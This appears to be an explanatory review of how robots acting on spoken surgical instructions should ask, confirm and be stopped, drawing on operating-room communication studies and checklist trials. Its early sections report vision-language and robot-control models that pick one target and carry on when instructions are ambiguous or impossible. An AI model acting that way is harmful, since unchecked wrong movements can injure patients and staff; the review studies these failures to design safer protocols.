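# Confirmation and clarification protocols for robots acting on spoken instructions

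## From a spoken instruction to a robot's action: terms and points of failure

A confirmation and clarification protocol is a set of rules for how a person and a robot communicate when the person gives the robot a spoken instruction. The rules specify when the robot asks a question, what it repeats before it moves, and how a person stops it once it is moving. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long followed similar rules, as have hospital staff who take orders by telephone. A robot needs them because speech is an imprecise way to specify a movement. The robot can mishear the words or misinterpret them, or the speaker may have left out something the movement depends on.

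Surgery is a good setting for studying the problem because surgeons have their hands full and ask for things aloud. Observers at three neurosurgical operations recorded constant talk, which masks and beeping monitors interfered with (*NeuroClick*, 2026). Some robots can already respond to some of these requests. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) describes a robotic scrub nurse that recognizes instrument names in speech and delivers the instruments with a robotic arm. *RoboAssist* (2026) lists another delivery robot, Quirubot, which combined speech recognition with a camera and a pick-and-place arm.

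Suppose a robot like these stands at the operating table. The tray holds a straight clamp and a curved one, and the surgeon says "give me the clamp." Later, a single clamp is closed on a blood vessel, and the surgeon says "take the clamp off." Removing a clamp from a vessel would require a somewhat more capable robot than handing over instruments does.

### One instruction, step by step

The surgeon's words go through several conversions before the arm moves. A speech recogniser turns sound into a transcript, and a language model interprets it. A vision system links that interpretation to objects in view. A planner then lays out the steps, and motors carry them out. If one of these stages fails and every later stage works correctly, the arm can move smoothly and competently toward the wrong thing. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of robot-control models, points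 out that failures of understanding propagate to perception, planning and control.

The first point of failure is mishearing. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four leading speech recognisers on eight public collections of recordings. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate was 19 to 31% on noisy speech. It was 170 to 668% on a collection of syllables, short words and sentences from children with a cleft lip and palate, because the recognisers output words that nobody had spoken. Most robot commands are also short ("clamp" is one syllable), but these recordings combine very short utterances with impaired speech, so they don't show how much the shortness alone contributes.

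Park, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, measured each stage of a complete chain from spoken command to response. Their assistant, VISA, displays scans and patient data for a surgeon at a robotic console but does not move the robot's arms. It missed its wake word, "davinci", in 34 of 300 attempts, and it transcribed "CT" as "city" and "lung" as "long". Of 240 test commands, 65.8% passed through every stage without an error. The share rises to 89.2% when it includes commands that a later stage repaired, and to 95.8% when it also includes those that succeeded after the user restated them. Much of the repair relied on guessing from context. For example, the researchers gave the language model a written rule to replace "city" with "CT". A wrong guess on a display takes the surgeon only a glance to notice, but if the assistant controlled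 an arm, the surgeon might not learn that it had guessed until the arm moved.

A robot can get the words of an instruction right and still misunderstand it. When one user asked VISA, "Could you reduce coronal image?", wanting a smaller picture, the system moved to a different slice of the scan. This was a misaligned action, which is an action that fits the robot's interpretation of the instruction but not what the speaker wanted. A robot that understands the request but drops the clamp has made a mechanical error instead. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, give "retract" as an example of an ambiguous surgical term, since it can mean pulling an instrument back or holding tissue aside.

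Then the robot has to find the object. Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, imagine a robot that has just left a kitchen containing two medical kits when its human partner asks, "Can you go back to the kitchen and grab the medical kit?" The phrase fits both kits, just as "the clamp" fits both clamps on the tray. "That one" would also fit both clamps if the speaker didn't point. An ambiguous instruction is one that fits two or more different actions in the situation where the speaker gives it. If someone takes one clamp off the tray, the same words become clear. According to *CLUE* (2026), older methods for matching a phrase to an object largely assume that there is a single right match. Given two clamps, such a method returns one without indicating that there was another.

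Newer models also guess when an instruction is ambiguous. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed six vision-language models photographs of real scenes and asked for action plans. When the instruction fitted several objects in the picture, the models held back on 2.6% of instructions. The researchers sorted the failures of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 by type, and the most common was picking one plausible target and carrying on. The test used still images and no robot, and the models were not explicitly told they could hold back. Telling them so helped a great deal. The models tested are also no longer the newest. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 5 at controlling robot arms on four tasks, but skill at stacking bowls is not evidence that a model will ask which bowl a person means.

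An instruction can name the right object and still be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a detail the action needs, such as how far to move or which tool to use. For example, "Move it a little to the left" doesn't specify a distance. Davila and colleagues use "slightly" as their example, and note that "move more left" is especially hard to turn into a precise movement during endoscopy, where the camera view keeps changing. *CLARA* (2026) found that, without guidance, models overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands, though its tests covered visual results and did not involve moving robots.

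The last failures occur in planning and movement. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models, which are single networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In simulation, each model attempted ordinary tasks and then impossible versions of them. When the instruction named an object or destination that was not in the scene, the models still completed the original task in 64.3% of runs on average.

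Hou and colleagues also found that when models failed to finish an impossible task, they had still attempted it rather than refused. In cases where a model could do the valid task but failed at the impossible one, the arm still made, on average, 59 to 74% of its normal approach toward the original target. They call this Failed Persistence. Prompting the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help, and in two models it damaged performance on valid tasks more than on impossible ones.

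One likely reason is that these models rely heavily on visual input. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly plain, a model called π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time without an instruction and 91.0% with one. Where the scene left the goal open, its success rate without an instruction fell to 5.8%. A robot that relies on the scene in this way may perform the usual action when the surgeon has just asked for an unusual one.

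A single model can also combine these steps. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, built a version of π0.5 that turns raw speech directly into motor commands. It responds three times faster than a system with a separate recogniser, but it produces no transcript for anyone to check. A designer could run a recogniser alongside it, though that transcript might not match how the model interpreted the speech.

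### Uncertainty, vagueness and ambiguity

Researchers do not agree on what to call these failures. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, University of Hamburg, 2026) quotes one author who writes "Uncertainty, also known as ambiguity." It cites seven studies, including the surgical work of Davila and colleagues, that classify missing information as ambiguity, and four that classify similar cases as uncertainty. Researchers mostly label vagueness as one or the other.

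Their own definitions start from the dictionary. Uncertainty means incomplete knowledge, as when a person asks for the toy car under the table and the robot cannot see whether a car is there. Vagueness means that a concept has no sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly." Ambiguity means that an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as in "pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples. These problems can occur together. In a room with several tables, "move closer to the table" is ambiguous about the table and vague about the distance.

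This confusion appears in other work. *CLUE* uses "Pick up the apple" to illustrate an underspecified instruction, and Sun and colleagues use almost the same sentence to illustrate ambiguity. The distinction matters because the remedies can differ. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues would have the robot move and look again, which requires nothing from the speaker. Looking again at two apples will never reveal which one the speaker wants, so the robot has to ask. For "thoroughly", it could state a sensible default and let the speaker correct it.

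The paper argues from definitions and examples and reports no experiment showing that robots do better when designers keep the categories apart. Some of its distinctions are also unclear. For example, it treats a word lost to passing noise as a form of ambiguity, although what the speaker said had one meaning. For designing a protocol, the useful distinction is between missing information that the robot can get with its own sensors and missing information that only the speaker can supply.

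### How people establish that a message got through

People have the same trouble with each other and usually fix it without noticing. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that a speaker has to do more than utter the right sentence, and that speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes." Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) apply this to naming things. A speaker who says "the Allen wrench" or, in our example, "the clamp" succeeds in referring to it only when both partners have established that the listener took the phrase as intended.

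Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding and divide it into the speaker's presentation and the listener's acceptance. A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice without hearing properly, may hear the words without understanding them, or may understand them. VISA's missed wake words are failures at the lowest of these levels, and its mistaken slice falls between hearing and understanding, so the same "please repeat" is a poor response to both.

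Clark and Brennan also hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just wait for signs of trouble. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a fitting reply. In one exchange they recorded, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the speaker says yes. A robot's fitting reply is often its movement. When the arm reaches for the curved clamp, a surgeon who is looking can see how the robot interpreted the request. With "take the clamp off", the surgeon sees this only as the clamp opens.

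The theory also explains why surgeons won't learn to speak in full specifications. People try to minimise the partners' total effort, and saying "the clamp" and letting the listener ask often takes less effort than composing a perfect description. *Interaction and feedback in a spoken language system* used this theory to design the feedback messages of a speech interface, so it can be applied to machines. But human partners judge what is "well enough" from moment to moment, while a robot's designer has to set that standard in advance.

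### Terms for the exchange

The term closed-loop communication comes from military radio, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work, and hospital teams now train in it.

| Term | Meaning | With the clamps |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | A question the robot asks because it cannot tell which of several actions the speaker wants | "The straight clamp or the curved one?" |
| Confirmation | A check that one particular reading of the instruction is right, before or while the robot acts on it | Any check on the reading "curved clamp" |
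| Explicit confirmation | The robot states its reading and waits for a yes before it acts | "Take the clamp off the vessel?", with the arm still |
| Implicit confirmation | The robot states its reading while it goes ahead, which leaves the speaker to object | "Curved clamp", with the arm already reaching |
| Read-back | The receiver repeats the instruction so that the sender can check it | "Take the clamp off." |
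| Hearback error | The sender fails to notice that a read-back is wrong | The surgeon asks for the straight clamp, the robot repeats "curved clamp", and the surgeon lets it pass |
| Closed-loop communication | The sender instructs, the receiver repeats, and the sender confirms | "Take the clamp off." "Take the clamp off." "Yes." |
| Needless question | A question asked when the robot's best reading was already right | The robot asks about the curved clamp when it had correctly settled on that one |
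| Missed question | A case in which the robot acted on a wrong reading without asking | The straight clamp arrives and the surgeon wanted the curved one |
| Help rate | The share of instructions on which the robot turns to a person | 12 requests for help in 100 instructions make 12% |

A read-back that only repeats the words shows that the speech recogniser worked, but not how the robot interpreted the instruction. If a surgeon says "give me the clamp" and the robot repeats "give me the clamp", the surgeon still does not know which clamp the robot will bring. For the surgeon to catch a wrong choice, the robot has to state its interpretation, such as "curved clamp".

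Missed questions trade off against needless ones. A robot with a help rate of 100% misses no questions but asks a great many needless ones. Luck also distorts the count of missed questions, since a robot that picks between two clamps at random will be right about half the time, and those correct guesses do not count as missed questions.

### Why a wrong movement is worse than a wrong answer

When a chatbot misreads a request, it gives a wrong answer, and the user can often ignore it or ask again. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and similar systems, contrasts them with purely virtual AI, which can also misinterpret a goal but does no direct harm in the physical world. It adds that automation is bringing people into close contact with these machines. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a safety survey, traces how a fault in one layer of software can spread to others and cause physical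 harm.

Some mistakes with the clamps are more serious than others. If the robot brings the wrong clamp from the tray, the surgeon can hand it back after losing a few seconds. Opening the clamp on the vessel too early causes bleeding, and closing it again does not reverse the blood loss. In both cases the arm also moves through space where people have their hands, so even a correct action can hurt someone if it comes at the wrong moment.

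An unambiguous instruction can be more dangerous than an ambiguous one. "Give me the clamp" might refer to either of two clamps, but little is at stake if the robot picks the wrong one. If "Take the clamp off" can refer to only one clamp, a robot that speaks up only when an instruction is ambiguous would remove it without asking, even if the speech recogniser had dropped a "don't" from the start of the sentence. The robot should ask for confirmation in this case, because a question about which clamp to remove wouldn't apply.

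### The order of a designer's tasks

Williams and colleagues break the making of a clarifying question into six stages. The robot identifies its uncertainty, decides whether to speak, chooses a form of utterance, selects the content, puts it into words and says it aloud. That sequence covers the question alone. A full protocol also has to deal with instructions that seem clear and movements that have already begun, which gives a longer list:

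1. Remove avoidable trouble before work starts, with agreed names for instruments and a clean audio channel.
2. Detect that an instruction is unclear. One tool is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to build sets of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate.
3. Decide whether to ask or act, given the delay that a question costs and the harm that a wrong action could do.
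4. Word the question so that a busy person can answer it quickly.
5. Choose which instructions the robot reads back, and whether it waits for a yes.
6. Give people a way to stop or correct the arm in mid-movement.
7. Limit the number of questions and confirmations, so that people still listen to them.
8. Test the whole exchange with real users, counting needless questions as well as missed ones.

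## How spoken instructions fail in operating rooms

Surgical teams rely largely on spoken requests, and for more than twenty years researchers have counted the exchanges that fail. Their counts show which problems remain even when the listener is a trained person who knows the instruments and can follow the operation.

### Four types of failure

Later studies take their categories of failure largely from *Communication failures in the operating room* by Lingard, Espin and colleagues (2004). Over three months in 2003, three trained observers spent 90 hours at 48 general and vascular operations, taking notes on 94 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses. They mostly watched the first two hours of an operation, when teams do most of their talking about the procedure. They recorded 421 exchanges about the operation, excluding social conversation, and the researchers classed 129 of them (about 31%)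 as failures.

The researchers judged each exchange on its timing (occasion), its information (content), whether it achieved its aim (purpose) and who took part (audience). One exchange can fail in several ways, so the shares for the four types of failure add up to more than 100%.

| Type | What went wrong | Number (share of 129 failures) | Share with a visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | The exchange came too late to be much use | 59 (45.7%) | 55.9% |
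| Content | Information was missing or wrong | 46 (35.7%) | 22.2% |
| Purpose | The issue stayed unresolved, or the aim was inappropriate | 31 (24.0%) | 45.5% |
| Audience | A key person was absent | 27 (20.9%) | 25.0% |

An occasion failure occurred when a surgeon asked, more than an hour into an operation, whether the patient had received antibiotics. Teams should ideally give them within 30 minutes of the incision, so the question came too late to serve as a reminder. A content failure occurred when a trainee anaesthetist asked whether a patient had an intensive care bed. The surgeon answered that the patient probably wouldn't need one and that there probably wasn't one free anyway. Nobody established whether anyone had requested a bed, or what the team would do if the patient needed one.

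In the example of a purpose failure, nurses were preparing a basin during an operation to remove part of a living donor's liver. They wondered whether it needed ice, didn't know, and didn't pursue the question. In a typical audience failure, nurses and an anaesthetist decided how to position the patient without a surgeon present. Sometimes the team had to reposition the patient when the surgeon arrived.

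Nobody in these examples misheard anything. The researchers would have counted a remark drowned out by an alarm as an occasion failure, but every occasion failure they recorded was a problem of timing. A robot with perfect speech recognition might do no better than the people did in any of these exchanges.

Of the 129 failures, 47 had an effect the observers could see, mostly extra work (23 failures), tension (16) or delay (10). In one case, a surgeon asked for a piece of equipment called a wishbone, but the room had the wrong one. He and the scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, had discussed this before. A colleague new to the division had to telephone for another while the surgeon made pointed suggestions.

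Only one failure was linked to a procedural error. A trainee anaesthetist put the wrong kind of line into a transplant patient. The surgeon objected too late, after the line was in, and the senior anaesthetist who chose it was absent at the time. Replacing the line took more than 30 minutes, and each step added to the risk. Lingard and colleagues add that the trainee's knowledge and supervision may have played a part.

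One error in 129 failures is too few to give a useful error rate. If the failures were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 4%. The observers also could not see an infection that developed a week later, or a shortage of equipment in the next theatre. Lingard and colleagues suspect that seemingly harmless failures also do damage, because a team that gets away with poor communication grows used to it. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

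The 31% figure depends on the researchers' judgement of how each exchange should have gone. Two observers can roughly agree on how many failures an operation had and still disagree about which exchanges failed. The researchers were also developing a pre-surgery checklist for teams, which they tested in a study published in 2008. A checklist is a natural remedy for late questions and absent colleagues.

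### The same categories on video

Video lets researchers replay an exchange before they judge it. In *Deconstructing intraoperative communication failures*, Hu, Arriaga and colleagues (2012) video-recorded and transcribed 22 hours of surgery across six complex operations. They sorted the failures into the same four types and added a category for failures in how the hospital itself passes on information. Each operation had between 13 and 48 failures. The overall rate was one every 8 minutes, compared with a rate that works out to one every 42 minutes from the 2004 figures.

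The mix of failures also differed, with audience and purpose each accounting for more than 40%, about twice their shares in the earlier study. Complex operations may well produce more unresolved questions, and a transcript makes them easier to spot, but the studies don't show how much each explanation contributes. The four types are therefore a reasonable checklist for a robot's protocol, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much effort each type deserves.

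Hu and colleagues also found that exchanges between disciplines, such as surgeon to nurse, failed nearly twice as often as exchanges within one. A robot that hands over instruments would take part only in exchanges between disciplines. About 81% of the failures led to extra discussion or work, so wasted effort was again the usual result.

Staff often keep these failures from doing more harm. Hu, Arriaga and colleagues (2012) recorded ten high-risk operations for *Protecting patients from an unsafe system*. In 43.7 hours, they found 33 delays or moments when the patient became less safe, with an average of about three contributing factors each. Communication problems were a recurring cause, but communication was also among the main ways staff recovered, along with vigilance and leadership. A scrub nurse who gets an odd request can look at the wound and work out what the surgeon probably meant.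 A hospital that replaces this nurse with a robot loses one of the people who catch mistakes, even if the robot makes no more mistakes than the nurse did.

### Failures that ended in a malpractice claim

In *Patterns of Communication Breakdowns Resulting in Injury to Surgical Patients* (Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues, 2007), surgeons reviewed 444 malpractice claims from four insurers and identified 60 cases in which a communication breakdown had harmed a patient. These cases contained 81 breakdowns, of which 92% occurred in speech and 64% occurred between one speaker and one listener.

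Only 30% of the breakdowns, or about 24, happened during an operation, while 38% happened before it and 32% after. Most commonly, a resident (a surgeon in training) failed to tell the attending surgeon, who is in charge, about a critical event, or two attending surgeons had a poor handover. A read-back can't help when nobody sends the message, so a robot that notices something the surgeon needs to know, such as a clamp slipping, has to speak without waiting for an instruction.

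Greenberg and colleagues found that the people involved differed in status in 74% of breakdowns, and that responsibility was unclear in 73%. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Surgeons outrank most of the people they talk to, so a difference in status is probably present in most exchanges that go well. Malpractice files don't cover those exchanges or near misses. The reviewers estimated that their proposed remedies, which included routine read-backs, could have prevented 45 to 73% of the breakdowns. They knew the outcomes of the cases when they made this estimate, and no one had tried the remedies in those cases.

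Malpractice claims are also an unrepresentative sample of harm. CRICO's *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022) summarises research in which claims involving communication errors were less likely to be dropped, denied or dismissed than other claims. A collection of successful claims would therefore overstate the share of injuries caused by communication errors. Designers also cannot combine these claims with the observers' counts to calculate how often a failed exchange injures someone, because the two come from different hospitals, years and kinds of event.

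### When the surgeon sits at a console

In today's robotic operating rooms, the surgeon generally steers the robot's arms by hand and gives spoken instructions to people. This arrangement makes talking harder. *Human Factors Approach to Improving Communication between Console Surgeon and Bedside Assistant* (Sutkin, Brommelsiek and colleagues) describes a surgeon who sits 10 to 20 feet from the assistant, facing away, with their head inside the console. The surgeon's voice comes out of a loudspeaker on the patient cart, the unit that carries the arms. Assistants told the researchers that the voice often sounded as if it were aimed at the ceiling.

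*Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* (Sutkin, Steele and colleagues, 2024) reports 687 events that disrupted conversation about the surgery, observed in 78 robotic operations over 215 hours. Operations averaged 8.8 events each, with a range from 1 to 28. About a fifth of the events came at a critical moment, and 94.8% delayed the operation.

The most common cause was someone being busy with another task, which accounted for 66.1% of events. Loud noise from equipment such as suction and fans accounted for 10.8%, and overlapping conversations for 4.2%. A better microphone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Noise can still cause serious failures. In one hernia repair, a trainee at the console kept operating because noise had blocked a request to hold.

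A companion study of non-robotic surgery, *Speech Communication Interference in the Operating Room* (Bachar, Brommelsiek and colleagues, 2024), had recorded fewer events, with 103 in 40 operations, or 2.6 per operation. The difference is consistent with consoles making communication harder, but the two sets of operations may have differed in length and difficulty, and the researchers did not assign patients to robotic or non-robotic surgery.

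Bachar and colleagues also timed the delays, which averaged 5 seconds. If delays in robotic surgery last about as long, nine of them would add up to 45 seconds in an operation of nearly three hours. More worryingly, in 27.2% of events nobody acknowledged or repeated the message, and it was lost.

Their observers agreed closely about what they saw, scoring 0.87 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, probably because interference leaves audible signs. Teano, Refaat and colleagues, in a poster also titled *Speech Communication Interference in the Operating Room*, list these signs as a speaker repeating a message, a listener failing to respond, and a listener asking for clarification. But a person who mishears an instruction and confidently carries on gives none of these signs, at least until someone notices the result. A count of interference would therefore largely overlook this error,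 which for a robot would mean failing to ask for clarification when it should have.

When an assistant doesn't reply to a surgeon at a console, the surgeon takes their head out of the console, leans back, twists round and repeats the message. In the 20 operations that Sutkin, Brommelsiek and colleagues observed, these conversations lasted 3 to 25 seconds, during which the surgeon was not directly watching the operation. If that also failed, the surgeon asked someone else to pass the message on.

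Simonson, Corpin and colleagues (2025), in *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room*, saw the same habit across 75 robotic operations. They counted the events in each operation and calculated which types rose and fell together. One of the strongest relationships was between surgeons leaning out and people clarifying messages. Operations with more overlapping conversations or more noise from machines also had more messages that got no response. Surgical residents, nurse anaesthetists and scrub technicians often acted as go-betweens.

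These are correlations between totals for whole operations, so they don't show which event led to which. A surgeon may lean out to clarify something, or a difficult operation may increase all of the totals. Simonson and colleagues conclude that miscommunication makes operations longer, but a longer operation also leaves more time for miscommunication. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a review, cites a study with the same limitation, in which each standard deviation of worse perceived communication was associated with 51 ml more estimated blood loss and 31 more minutes of operating time. Heavy bleeding would lengthen an operation and strain the team's communication even if everyone had spoken clearly beforehand.

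### Requests that people hear but cannot interpret

Some instructions are heard correctly but still leave the listener unsure what to do. In *Role of requests and communication breakdowns in the coordination of teamwork*, Ivarsson and Åberg studied requests for a nurse to pause a patient's ventilator so that the chest stays still while the team takes certain images of the aorta. They analysed 115 of these pauses in 58 hours of video from a Swedish hospital. In 13 of them (11%), someone had to correct or clarify what had been said.

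The problem was often timing. In one case, a radiology nurse called out, "Then we would very much like an apnoea." The anaesthetic nurse could not tell whether to stop the ventilator at once or prepare to stop it, and asked after several seconds of silence. In another, the anaesthetic nurse answered "apnoea, yes" and stopped the ventilator, but the radiology nurse couldn't tell whether it had stopped and had to ask. Ivarsson and Åberg suggest adding "now" or "soon" to such requests. "Give me the clamp" is ambiguous in the same way, since the surgeon may want the clamp in hand or only want it ready.

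Spoken instructions can also leave place and direction unclear. In *Ambiguity in robotic surgical instruction* (Brian, Sterponi and colleagues, 2025), four instructors coached an actor who made scripted mistakes while performing practice tasks on a surgical robot. The researchers counted 964 expressions whose meaning depended on context, or 7.5 a minute. Examples include "pull right here", "grab this and lift it" and "turn the camera towards the left", where "left" could mean the patient's left or the speaker's. In 53% of instruction episodes, the instructor used such words without pointing or drawing on the screen.

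This rate measures how often a misunderstanding was possible, and is only weak evidence of how often one occurred. "It" is clear just after someone has named the suture, and an actor following a script had little chance to be confused. The rate is still a useful warning, because a robot that asked about every such word would interrupt every eight seconds.

Instrument names also cause difficulty. Hofer, Koch and colleagues (2015) describe misunderstandings over a requested instrument as a common cause of delay. In *'not these scissors, the other scissors.'*, they compared how 15 scrub nurses at three clinics described 35 instruments.

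### What this asks of a robot

None of these studies observed a robot that acts on spoken instructions, so applying their findings to one is an inference that could be wrong in places. A robot is not intimidated by a senior surgeon and can keep listening while it does something else, but it will make mistakes that a nurse would not, such as transcribing "CT" as "city". The inference is safest for failures by people, because they will be just as busy when a robot is talking to them. Present systems barely talk to surgeons, however. *Scalpel, please* (Riener, Hjalmarson and Luo, 2025) reviewed robotic scrub nurses and found that surgeons direct them by voice, gesture and gaze but get little information back.

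Lingard's occasion failures suggest that a robot should ask while the answer can still change what it does. It also needs to ask when the surgeon can listen, which may not be at the same time. There is almost no time to ask during the handover. Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, analysed video from a British hospital and found that a scrub nurse who stood close and followed the surgeon's movements passed an instrument in under a second. Asking "straight or curved?" takes longer. A robot that can predict that a clamp will soon be needed could ask during a lull, before the surgeon holds out a hand. Bachar and colleagues found that people, too, sometimes succeeded by delaying a request until the listener had finished a competing task. Once the clamp is on the vessel, though, waiting too long to ask can mean that it is removed late.

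To avoid content failures, the robot has to get any information the action requires that the speaker left out. It may have to ask whose left "left" means, or whether "the clamp" means now or soon, if its cameras don't make this clear. As in the intensive care bed example, the reply can also omit the important detail. If the robot asks "straight or curved?" and the surgeon says "whatever's there", the robot may choose for itself only if either clamp would do. Wrong information is harder to handle because the instruction may sound complete. The robot can catch it only by comparing the words with something else, such as what it sees.

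A robot should not let an unanswered question drop, as the nurses did with the ice, or treat silence as a yes. Teano and colleagues describe a caesarean section in which a scrub technician asked for an instrument count, a check that nothing has been left inside the patient. The nurse was typing across the room, four conversations were going on and the baby was crying. The technician kept repeating the request until the nurse responded. A robot could likewise hold its arm still and repeat its question until someone answers, but this would soon become a nuisance if the question were only about a clamp on the tray. In that case, it might ask once more at the next pause and then say that it has not brought a clamp, so that the surgeon doesn't assume one is coming.

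Spoken instructions can also fail when it is unclear whom the surgeon is addressing. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a review, found that the most frequent communication problem was having to repeat information, which happened when staff couldn't hear the surgeon's directions or tell whom they were for. A surgeon who says "take the clamp off" may be talking to the assistant. If the robot also responds, its arm and the assistant's hand may reach for the same vessel. The robot can also mistake an answer meant for someone else for a reply to its own question. If it asks whether to remove the clamp and the surgeon says "yes" to a nurse's question about the lights, the robot may take that as confirmation and move its arm.

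The robot also has to identify whose answer to follow. The surgeon usually knows which clamp to use, but the anaesthetist may be the one who knows whether the patient can tolerate its removal. If a resident relays an instruction from a surgeon at a console, the robot receives it second-hand. Because unclear responsibility was so common in the malpractice cases, the team should decide before the operation who may give the robot which instructions, and which relayed instructions it has to check with the surgeon.

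## Before work starts: briefings, checklists and a clear audio channel

A team can settle some questions about spoken instructions before work starts. If the surgeon says beforehand that "the clamp" means the curved one, the robot doesn't have to ask during the operation. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from human teams, which have tried briefings, checklists and better audio equipment.

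### Fewer failures after a short briefing

Lingard's group, whose 2004 study supplied the four types of failure, later tested a remedy. In *Evaluation of a preoperative checklist and team briefing* (Lingard, Regehr and colleagues, 2008), surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists at a Canadian teaching hospital held a short checklist-based talk before 302 procedures. Trained observers counted the same four types of failure in 86 procedures before the briefings began and 86 afterwards. The average fell by two thirds, from 3.95 failures per procedure to 1.31.

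Such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group, and an observer in the room could probably tell whether the team was holding briefings. The drop would also be closer to half if measured from the group's 2004 figures, which work out to about 2.7 failures per operation. Briefings probably prevent some failures, though the exact proportion is uncertain.

About a third of the briefings (34%) visibly changed what the team knew or did, for example by revealing a problem or prompting a decision. That is a reasonable result for a short conversation, but it also means that staff see no obvious benefit on most days.

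### Do checklists help patients?

The best-known tool of this kind is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the nurses raise any problems with equipment.

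Large studies of surgical safety checklists have produced different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before a checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures in three-month periods before and after hospitals across the province adopted a checklist.

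The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, but in random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist at intervals of three to four weeks, which helped the researchers separate its effect from any general improvement over time.

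| Study | Setting | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 specialties in 2 Norwegian hospitals | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

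The studies defined and recorded complications differently, so the changes in their complication rates are more comparable than the rates themselves. The Norwegian figure of 11.5% covers only procedures in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all procedures after the switch was 12.4%.

### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients may have had less to gain from the checklist, since about 61% of the procedures were day cases and a fifth were on the eyes. But the death rate also fell only slightly among patients who stayed in hospital, from 1.71% to 1.58%, although it started close to the rates in the other two studies. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the Ontario results are compatible with a modest benefit but not with deaths falling by almost half, as they did in the eight-hospital study.

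Poor compliance is another possible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, cites an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. Researchers have found much lower compliance elsewhere. *Beyond compliance*, a 2025 review of 13 observational studies, put it at 73% overall. In a small 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations.

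Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of procedures, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. Emergencies could partly explain that difference, because a team rushing to save a patient has less time for a checklist and the patient is more likely to die anyway. In Norway, the checklist still helped when staff used all three parts in about 73% of procedures, so incomplete use could explain the Ontario result only if actual use there was much lower.

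A third explanation is safety culture, meaning roughly whether staff take safety seriously and feel able to speak up. *Optimize Briefings and Debriefings*, training material from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes half of the reductions in deaths to the culture a hospital already had. But the paper it cites is about changes in staff attitudes after the checklist was introduced, and the checklist may have caused those changes. Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in culture in Norway, although complications fell. Training is another possible explanation. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme when they introduced the checklist.

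People may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams still knew that their hospital had joined a WHO programme. The Norwegian trial is better protected against this problem, though it had only five specialties to randomise, and orthopaedics rose from 33% of procedures before the switch to 55% after it. The drop in complications remained after adjustment for specialty and timing.

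After one of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study adopted the checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Across all eight, correct antibiotic use rose from 56% to 83%. A checklist can protect patients by fixing one bad habit like this, even if the team communicates no better than before. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time would see less benefit, which may partly explain what happened in Ontario.

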